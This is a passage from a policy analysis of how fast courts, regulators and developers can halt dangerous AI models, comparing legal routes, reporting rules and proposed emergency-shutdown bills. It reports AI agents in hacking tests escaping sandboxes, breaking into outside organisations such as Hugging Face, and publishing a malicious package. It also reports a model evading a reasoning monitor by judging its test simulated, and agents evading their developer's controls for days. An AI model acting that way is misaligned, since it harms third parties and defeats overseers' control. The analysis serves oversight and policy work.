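Some systems need to be shut down in stages, in a safe order. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where suddenly cutting the power can cause the explosion the operator wanted to prevent. Under US workplace-safety law, a judge who stops an imminently dangerous operation must allow the workers needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

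An AI agent might be halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database when the order arrives. The operator could block new tasks, let the agent finish the record it is copying, save the logs and then revoke its credentials. This might take minutes. If the agent is attacking other computers, however, the operator should revoke its credentials first.

### What if the company disobeys?

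A company that disobeys a US court order can be held in contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge can impose a fine that grows each day until the company obeys, or jail a responsible executive. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened. A company generally can't defend itself by arguing that the order was unlawful. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had ignored an injunction instead of first challenging it in court.

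Contempt proceedings can be slow when a company claims to be complying. From January 2024 a court order required Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment systems outside its App Store. Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27 per cent on the sales. The judge held Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025, more than 15 months after the order took effect.

Daily penalties make a company obey an order only if they are large enough. A company that violates a final FTC order can owe a little over $50,000 per violation, and each day the violation continues counts separately. If a provider earns $10 million a day from a model and a judge counts one violation per day, the penalty is about 0.5 per cent of that revenue. A judge who counted a violation for each customer could impose far more. Wilful violations of export controls can each bring a fine of up to $1 million and up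 to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why Anthropic obeyed at once.

An authority has to detect disobedience before it can punish it. It can test whether the model still responds by sending requests from several accounts and countries, directly and through each cloud reseller. These tests can show only that public access has ended, because a provider could still run the model internally or offer it under another name. An inspector can look for a renamed model by comparing its answers with answers recorded before the halt, though a small change to the model would make the comparison less certain.

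To confirm that a company has stopped using a system internally, the authority needs server records, a sworn statement from the company, or someone inside it. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic, in its October letter, proposed placing outside safety auditors in leading AI companies, paid by a state-run fund. Such an auditor could check a halt within hours, whereas a regulator without one might have to trust the company, as California's DMV initially did with Cruise.

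### Does halting one model achieve anything?

Critics of the Fable 5 order argued that it made nobody safer because other models could do the same things. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, pointed out that the jailbreak also worked on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Maldonado argues that before restricting an American hosted model, officials should have to show that its dangerous ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. Otherwise, she says, a halt pushes users towards models that no US authority can monitor or switch off.

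This argument is weak when the danger is a fault in one product, such as the blood-thinner update, but much stronger when many models share the dangerous ability.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya found a tension between Anthropic's claim that its model is uniquely dangerous and its claim that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. Both claims can be partly true, since a jailbreak may release only abilities that weaker models also have. The public record doesn't establish whether that was the case with Fable.

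The existence of similar models is also a poor reason to leave a dangerous one online, because if every regulator reasoned this way, none of the models would ever be stopped. Regulators would do better to halt several together where the law allows it. Experience with piracy websites supports this. Danaher and colleagues found that when British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, users mostly moved to other piracy sites and did not use legal services more. Later blocks of 19 and then 53 sites did increase the use of legal services.

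Maldonado's test would be hard to apply in an emergency, because comparing many models properly can take longer than the order itself. Officials could impose a short halt and make the comparison within a few days. If freely available models did the same thing just as well, there would be little reason to continue the halt.

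## How do these timelines compare with the speed of harm?

A few days is quick for an official who has to weigh evidence about a model, but some AI systems do their damage in less than a day. An AI agent can break into a company's computers within hours, so an order that takes three days might prevent none of the harm. A chatbot may harm a vulnerable user over many months, in which case the same order might prevent most of it.

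### Break-ins that took hours

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a sandbox that was meant to be cut off from the internet. On 8 July the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in internal software, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but the public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without its usual safeguards.

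Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The company announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended.

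OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Google and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. All three companies had used the same testing contractor, Irregular, and in each case a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access.

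| Whose model | Break-in began | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July 2026 | 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September |
| Google, three companies | May | Google told in late July | September |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 or 6 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in British government tests | July | Not stated | 4 August |

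The Google dates come from TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to a Wednesday, a day earlier than the Associated Press did. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. It documented 19 actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that the institute said it contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. The institute could act that fast because it was running the tests itself.

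Each of Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it before the software registry's own security system removed it about an hour later. No court or regulator could have intervened in that hour. An order ending public access to Mythos 5 would not have helped either, because the model was running in a private test.

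The cause of the break-ins lasted much longer than any one of them. Anthropic's first incident happened in January, and the same contractor's tests were still causing others months later. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, seven months after it happened, when it had already found the other three. If someone had noticed it at once, an order to pause such tests could have prevented the rest.

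### How fast human attackers move with AI

An intruder's breakout time is the time between first getting into a network and reaching a second system inside it. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the average among criminal groups fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. TechRadar reported that in one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out four minutes after they got in.

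CrowdStrike, which sells protection against these attacks, attributes the acceleration partly to AI, but its average doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who did not. The figures are better evidence of how little time defenders have than of how much time AI saves attackers.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers a Google report on a case in which AI's role is clearer. An intruder who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems set up AI agents there that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents changed their internet addresses and fixed their own errors without an operator.

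Attackers also need less time to exploit newly published flaws. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that groups linked to China had exploited critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration. If an AI model had produced such a demonstration, an official who learned of it and took a day to restrict the model would be too late to protect some victims.

### Harm that builds over months or years

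The boy in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* began using the company's chatbot in April 2023 and died ten months later, in February 2024. The company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, 31 months after he started using one. Almost any legal procedure in this field could have finished in that time, but the company made the change without a court order.

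OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people a week. A fault in the model's replies could therefore reach many people within a week, even if it affected only a small fraction of conversations. The estimate does not measure how many of the users who showed these signs were harmed by ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

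Florida's pending motion against OpenAI addresses this kind of harm. The state wants the court to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, Stan reports. If the judge took another month to decide, an order could still protect most of the people who use the chatbot in the following year.

Faulty automated decisions can continue even longer. From October 2013 to August 2015, software used by Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared people's benefits with their averaged annual income and wrongly claimed debts from more than 400,000 of them. The government abandoned the method in November 2019, days before a federal court declared one such debt invalid.

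An AI model that judged benefit claims could repeat a mistake as these two systems did, though neither was AI in the modern sense. Government agencies ran both systems, so the people with the power to stop them would also have had to admit the error. Before Robodebt started, a government lawyer had warned that income averaging would be unlawful. The scheme lasted four years because officials did not act on what they knew, and a faster court procedure would have helped only after someone sued.

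Some harm falls between these extremes. Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images for days, so a worldwide order within the first day or two could have prevented many of them.

### Forecasts about harms that have not happened

No AI system has permanently escaped human control, and nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with a model's help, so the following timings are forecasts.

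The laboratory work would probably be the slow part of a biological attack. A person might question a model for weeks or months while obtaining materials and correcting mistakes. In that time, the provider could notice the pattern of questions and close the account, or an authority could order it to do so. A halt would accomplish much less once the attacker had saved the instructions, and almost nothing once a pathogen had been released. The first patients might not fall ill for days, and investigators might need weeks to discover that the attacker had used a model.

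A lasting loss of control could begin with an agent copying a model's weights to computers outside the developer's reach, which might take hours. After that, the authorities would face the same problem as with an open-weight model, except that the copies might try to hide. In July, OpenAI's agents evaded the company's controls for days, which is a warning about the first stage. But OpenAI could still shut the model down, and its report does not describe the agents copying the model elsewhere.

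### Why the developer usually knows first

A hosted model's developer holds the records of what users asked, what the model answered, and what its agents did. Victims often notice nothing. By the time Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

The records are also too large for an outsider to search without the developer's tools. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Developers also find deliberate misuse by searching their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company disrupts such operations itself and then shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", so Anthropic decides when to share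 it.

A company can hold the records without the right people reading them in time. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to one of the hacking tests, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline and fixed several weaknesses. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents escaped again the next day. Representative Greg Casar raised both alerts in a letter to the company. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

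Stopping the model was also slow. OpenAI ended the test on 20 July but did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July, and it shut down another related version on 29 July. By contrast, Anthropic closed two public models in under five hours in June. A research model may be harder to stop because copies are spread across many experiments, and closing a public service would not cut them all off.

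Outsiders sometimes find out first. On 4 September 2026, researchers published a report on about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the episode for weeks. The company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

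Even developers may not know the full extent of the problem. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The incidents included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it added safeguards. A regulator that received a report on every incident would have needed a way to pick out the few that called for a halt.

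### How soon must the developer tell an authority?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident that count:

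- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused nowhere near that much damage, so only the fourth category might cover it. Even that is doubtful, because the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

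The Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to halt a model, so it would have to pass the report to someone who can. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, which protects companies' secrets but could slow detection elsewhere. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public announcement, and might not have looked if OpenAI had filed only a confidential report. SB 53 does let members of the public report incidents, and it protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers.

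Article 73, one of two sets of reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, ten if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. These deadlines will probably matter little until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

For general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI would have met the five-day deadline in July, although the break-in had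 ended at least a week before the company learned that its model was involved.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would leave a similar gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger, but the bill might not require a company to report a repeat of it.

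### How long each route takes

The table measures court cases from the filing of the lawsuit and most other routes from the authority's first warning or the event that prompted it. "Est." marks an estimate, and a dash means there are too few cases to give a figure.

| Route | Fastest | Typical | Slow | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange's automatic halt | Seconds | Seconds | 15 seconds | Trading |
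| Temporary restraining order, including the FTC's | Same day | 4 to 14 days | About 4 weeks | Usually one account, function or practice |
| FAA grounding | 1 day | 3 days | 135 days | One type of aircraft |
| Commerce Department export letter | About 1 day | — | — | Foreign access; in June 2026, all access |
| Privacy-law ban | 2 days | 10 days | 7 weeks, without a ban | A hosted service in one country |
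| California driving permit | 6 days | — | 22 days | Driverless cars in California |
| Suspension or withdrawal of a medicine | 1 week | 3 to 4 months | 2½ years | Sales of one medicine |
| National blocking order | 8 days | — | 12 days | Most access from one country |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Days (est.) | 3 to 6 weeks (est.) | — | A general-purpose model in the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | 1 to 2 weeks (est.) | 7 to 9 weeks (est.) | No time limit | An AI system in one EU country |
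| Preliminary injunction, including the FTC's | 10 days | 2 to 4 months | 9 to 12 months | The same as a TRO, but for longer |
| FCC action | 16 days, for a warning | — | More than a year (est.) | AI-generated phone calls |
| Consumer-product recall | 18 days, by agreement | — | 3½ years | Household goods |
| FTC administrative order | 4 months | — | 2 years | A business practice, or a model trained on unlawfully obtained data |
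| Car-safety recall | — | 28 months, by agreement | More than 9 years | A faulty car or its software |

Of these routes, only the exchanges' automatic halts reliably take less than a day. In a day, an intruder moving at the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports could go from one system to the next about 50 times. Export controls and privacy law are the only two routes that have stopped a whole hosted model or chatbot within two days, and both rest on narrow legal grounds.

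### What a delay costs

The cost of waiting depends on whether the harm stays constant or grows. In the following example, all the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose first that a faulty model harms people at a constant rate of *r* per hour. If the halt comes after *T* hours, the total harm is:

**total harm = r × T**

For the hospital model that recommends too much blood thinner, waiting twice as long to halt it doubles the number of people harmed, because the number of patients stays about the same from week to week.

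Now suppose that an agent breaks into computers and uses each of them to attack others, so that the number of compromised computers doubles every *d* hours. If it starts with *N* computers, the total after *T* hours is:

**total harm = N × 2^(T/d)**

In the table, the constant harm affects 10 people an hour. The growing harm starts with 10 computers, and that number doubles every 24 hours.

| Halt after | People harmed at a constant rate | Computers compromised, doubling daily |
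|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 60 | 12 |
| 3 days | 720 | 80 |
| 19 days | 4,560 | About 5.2 million |

A developer that noticed the problem quickly and acted on its own might halt the system in six hours. Fable 5 was shut down roughly three days after its launch. A halt would take 19 days if a developer noticed the problem at once and used all 15 days that SB 53 allows, and a court then took four days to issue an order, as in *Doe v. OpenAI*.

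After three days, the attack on computers still looks like a smaller problem than the constant harm, which it overtakes only on the eighth day. An official who ranked incidents by the number of victims so far would give the attack too little attention while it was still easy to contain. The official would do better to ask how fast the number was growing.

With these numbers, a shorter reporting deadline would prevent far more harm than a faster court ruling. If the court ruled in one day instead of four, but reporting still took 15 days, the halt would come after 16 days, with about 655,000 computers compromised. If the developer instead reported within 24 hours and the court still took four days, the halt would come after five days, with 320 computers compromised.

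Real attacks do not keep doubling for long, because defenders fix the flaw or the attacker runs out of vulnerable targets. If the number of compromised computers doubled every 12 hours, the formula would give nearly 3 trillion after 19 days, far more than exist. The formula also assumes that every new break-in depends on the model. A self-spreading program released by the agent would keep spreading after the halt.

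### Which harms can an order interrupt?

A court or regulator has time to interrupt harm that continues for weeks and depends on the model at every step, such as wrong drug doses, unfair benefits decisions, and a chatbot's harm to future users. An order can also stop a known person from continuing to misuse a hosted model, if someone identifies the account.

Only the developer's own controls can stop a break-in that lasts a few hours, or a single answer that gives someone dangerous instructions. These controls have to work automatically, as Knight Capital's limits on trading orders should have, because even the developer's staff may not notice in time. A later order from a court or regulator can prevent a repetition but can't undo the first incident.

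Anthropic later checked its controls against its incidents and found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main ones, and that the system that screens actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Its new live monitors also caught this behaviour reliably. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the test environment as simulated.

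Those results may be too favourable, since Anthropic already knew what it was looking for. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had also left its usual safeguards off during the tests to measure what the models could do. A regulator could not have halted the break-ins in time, but a rule adopted beforehand could have required live monitoring and a verified barrier between the model and the internet whenever a company tests a model without its safeguards.

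## What would emergency powers enacted in advance change?

Before a crisis, a legislature can pass a law that sets who may order a halt, on what evidence and for how long. The most serious legal objection to a halt today is that no statute clearly allows it, and that objection would be much harder to make against an order issued under such a law.

Four American proposals for emergency powers were under discussion by early December 2026, but none had become law. Representative Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both date from 23 July. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

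*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report California's government published on 18 November, recommends giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The fourth design is a federal bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic drafted the bill and circulated it in Congress, and that Politico published it on 16 October.

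| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California report | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident has already occurred | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A dangerous system whose developer refuses to contain it | Nearly the same risk as in the FRONTIER Act |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
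| Proof | The Secretary's own determination | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | For the Legislature to set | Enough to persuade the judge, who owes Commerce no deference |
| Takes effect | When issued | When the developer receives it | At once | When the judge grants it |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | Agency hearing, then a federal trial court | By a court, while the model stays off | The judge decides first |
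| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | For the Legislature to set | Contempt of court |
| Status | Introduced | In committee | Recommendations only | Anthropic is revising it |

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

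California could move sooner, as its legislators can propose new bills from 7 December and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed state ballot measure that would create a commission that could issue emergency orders. The commission would certify frontier companies every year and could revoke their certificates, which would give California something like the permit it used to stop Cruise's driverless taxis.

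Other governments already have some of these powers. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request a recall of a general-purpose model. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when existing law may not be enough to deal with an emergency, such as a disruption of health services that threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations can forbid particular activities, but they lapse after 30 days, or if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. The Act was not written for AI, and the government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a minister would probably hesitate to use it against one company's model.

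### What counts as an emergency?

Under the bill that Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security may act only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
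- the system hides an ability, an intention or an action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

In one way, this trigger comes too late. Suppose a researcher shows that a model gives anyone workable instructions for making a nerve agent. If nobody has used them yet, there has been no incident, and the Secretary could not order anything. The jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 order would probably not have qualified either.

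In another way the trigger is very loose, because the last item on the list has no minimum level of harm. It could cover a coding agent that deletes a file it was supposed to keep. The bill requires the Secretary's response to be proportionate to the incident, but developers have been investigating so many incidents that an official looking for a reason to act against a company could still find one in almost any week.

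The bill also covers only companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary can change these definitions by rule, but as written they leave out a start-up with a dangerous model and a company that only publishes its model's weights.

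The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before a frontier model causes harm, if the model presents an imminent risk of a catastrophe. The bill uses the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's SB 53. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The power also covers models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, so it could apply to a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

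Neither federal bill would do much about a common kind of fault, such as the wrong doses the model recommends in the blood-thinner example. The FRONTIER Act would not apply, no matter how many patients bled, because the model does not build a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably apply only after the tenth death or the first $100 million in damage, and by then the Food and Drug Administration might already have acted under its older powers.

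Officials would also have trouble measuring some of these dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or even a model's ability to help with biological weapons. It compares the problem to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

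The FRONTIER Act addresses an argument that proved important in June, when Anthropic showed that other models could reproduce the jailbreak's results. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not qualify for this exception by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. It might still argue that help from a rival's model is "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses elsewhere in the same definition.

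### A Friday-night attack on hospitals

The following timings are illustrative. Suppose a company asks an AI agent running on an American provider's servers to collect hospital price lists. At 9 pm on a Friday, the agent starts using stolen passwords to enter hospital networks and locking staff out of patient records.

At 3 am on Saturday, one hospital's security team traces the attack to the provider's model and calls both the provider and the government. The provider closes the customer's account, but the agent has already opened others. The provider refuses to shut down the whole model because thousands of other customers, some of them hospitals, depend on it.

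Officials could not yet show the ten deaths or $100 million in damage specified in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, so they would have to call the attack a loss of control. That seems right, because nobody asked the agent to break in. The Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and lawyers would draft the order. This might take four hours with good preparation, or perhaps 12 if officials were asleep or disagreed.

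The decision would be harder if a criminal had told the agent to attack the hospitals. The provider could then argue that the system was pursuing the goal its operator intended. If the Secretary accepted that argument, the government might have to wait until deaths or damage reached the threshold.

An order under California's proposal would probably take about as long. The power applies when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, so officials would first have to ask the company to contain it and wait for an answer. They would have fewer people to consult, and the order would stand while a court reviewed it.

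Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to write a petition, gather evidence that the attack could injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and find a judge. Federal judges can rule quickly, even at weekends. In March 2025, lawyers in *J.G.G. v. Trump* sued early on a Saturday to stop deportations, and a judge in Washington granted a first order that morning and a broader one in the evening. But that judge did not have to decide how an AI agent worked, and *Doe v. OpenAI*, which concerned a single account, took four days. A decision might therefore take from 15 hours to just over three days.

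| Proposal | Detection | Decision | Compliance | Model stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 6 hours | 4 to 12 hours | 1 to 5 hours | After 11 to 23 hours, on Saturday |
| California report | 6 hours | 4 to 12 hours | 1 to 5 hours | After 11 to 23 hours, on Saturday |
| Anthropic's draft | 6 hours | 15 to 80 hours | 1 to 5 hours | After 22 to 91 hours, between Saturday evening and Tuesday afternoon |

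A judge who acts quickly could take only slightly longer than a Secretary who acts slowly. The greater danger is that the judge takes days. If the agent started with two hospitals and the number doubled every 12 hours, it would reach about eight hospitals after 23 hours and about 380 after 91.

These estimates assume that the hospital traced the attack. If officials had to wait for the provider's report, the 15 days the *AI Kill Switch Act* allows would exceed everything else in the table. California's report recommends 48 hours for critical incidents, which is still more than twice the longest estimate for a halt by state order. California's existing 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life might shorten the wait if the attack met the state's definition of a critical incident.

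The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed body that checks a developer's safety work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organisation that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This would be useful for a danger that an evaluator finds in testing, but three days is far too long for an attack already under way.

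### Should the judge come first?

Supporters of executive orders usually argue first that they are fast. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024 and revived the idea two years later, after a summer of incidents. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that worked together to defeat their developers' security.

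They also argue that a statute would give companies what Obernolte, describing his own bill, calls "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The shutdown of Fable 5 strengthened this argument. Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026), published a day after the order, presents the shutdown as further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable system. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend an American developer's main products with little warning.

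In its 15 October letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report risks to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if a catastrophe seemed near. Stanciuc reports that the court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. In a letter sent five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block risky models. Shutdown controls make it possible to turn a model off, but they don't establish who has the authority to require it.

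*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that several safety advocates think Anthropic's federal draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. They object that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model online.

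A sensible judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition. In a close case, though, the provider's lawyers could point out that every factor listed in the statute counts against a halt. The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model, so the government would have no other way to halt one if the judge refused or took too long.

The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's letter to Newsom. According to Hashim, the draft's wording would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out the procedure Anthropic recommended to California. On 20 October, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic had called its wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the conflict may disappear.

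Hashim says the draft comes from a company that wants to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. Anthropic does have an interest in making halts difficult, but its experience is also a good argument for involving a judge. In June the government did not have to show its tests to anyone outside the executive branch, and a judge would at least have asked for them.

### Misuse, mistakes and lost confidence

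Officials could misuse a shutdown power by hinting that they might use it. A Secretary who can quickly take a company's main product offline could mention that power while asking the company for something else, such as a lower price on a government contract or chatbot answers more favorable to the President. The company would have good reason to agree, and no court would hear about it because there would be no order to review.

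State officials have political motives too. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he presented the California report as an answer to President Trump. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the week the report came out, seeking to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If the same office could also request or order a shutdown, OpenAI might settle on worse terms than the facts justified.

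Honest officials will also make mistakes, because they will have to decide within hours, often with evidence from a rival company or a frightened victim. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX quickly because an aeroplane crash is hard to misinterpret, but a log of an agent's actions can have several explanations, and the people best able to interpret it work for the provider.

Enacting emergency powers in advance could raise or lower foreign customers' confidence in American models. These customers already know that the US government can cut them off, because it did so in June. They might find it more reassuring to have a statute that sets out when this can happen, for how long, and how the provider can challenge it than to face a secret letter under an export law. The statute would still not help a customer whose software stopped working overnight, such as a hospital in Munich.

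### When is acting first worth the cost?

A simple comparison shows how sure an official needs to be. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real. Let *H* be the harm that an immediate halt prevents while a court would still be deciding, and let *C* be what the halt costs users and the provider in that time. Acting first is worthwhile if:

**p × H > C**

In the hospital example, suppose a court would need three days. Shutting down the whole model costs $30 million a day, or $90 million. If the danger is real, the attack would do another $900 million of harm in those three days, counting injuries in money for simplicity.

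| Order | Cost of three days | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Act first if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the model to stop the hospital attack | $90 million | $900 million | 10% |
| Disable only the agents' access to outside networks | $3 million | $900 million | 0.3% |
| Shut down the model because it gives bad tax advice | $90 million | $30 million | Never |

An official who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the attack would spread should therefore shut the model down, even though the order would probably turn out to be unnecessary. At the same odds, a court asking whether harm was likely would refuse to order a shutdown. This difference is the best argument for letting an official act before a court does when the harm is very large. The argument does not apply to the tax advice, where waiting for a judge does less harm than the halt.

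The narrow order in the second row requires so little certainty that an official could issue it almost immediately, then decide on the rest after speaking to the provider. These figures make Anthropic's preference for disabling one agent or one customer look reasonable, provided the narrow measure works.

The result changes if a mistaken halt lasts longer than three days. If officials took 45 days to admit an error, the mistake would cost $1.35 billion. If the danger were real, acting first would still add only three days of shutdown, because the court would have stopped the model after that anyway. The chance of real danger would then have to be above about 63 per cent, rather than 10 per cent, for acting first to be worthwhile. A power to act first is therefore much easier to defend if someone independent can end a mistaken order within days.

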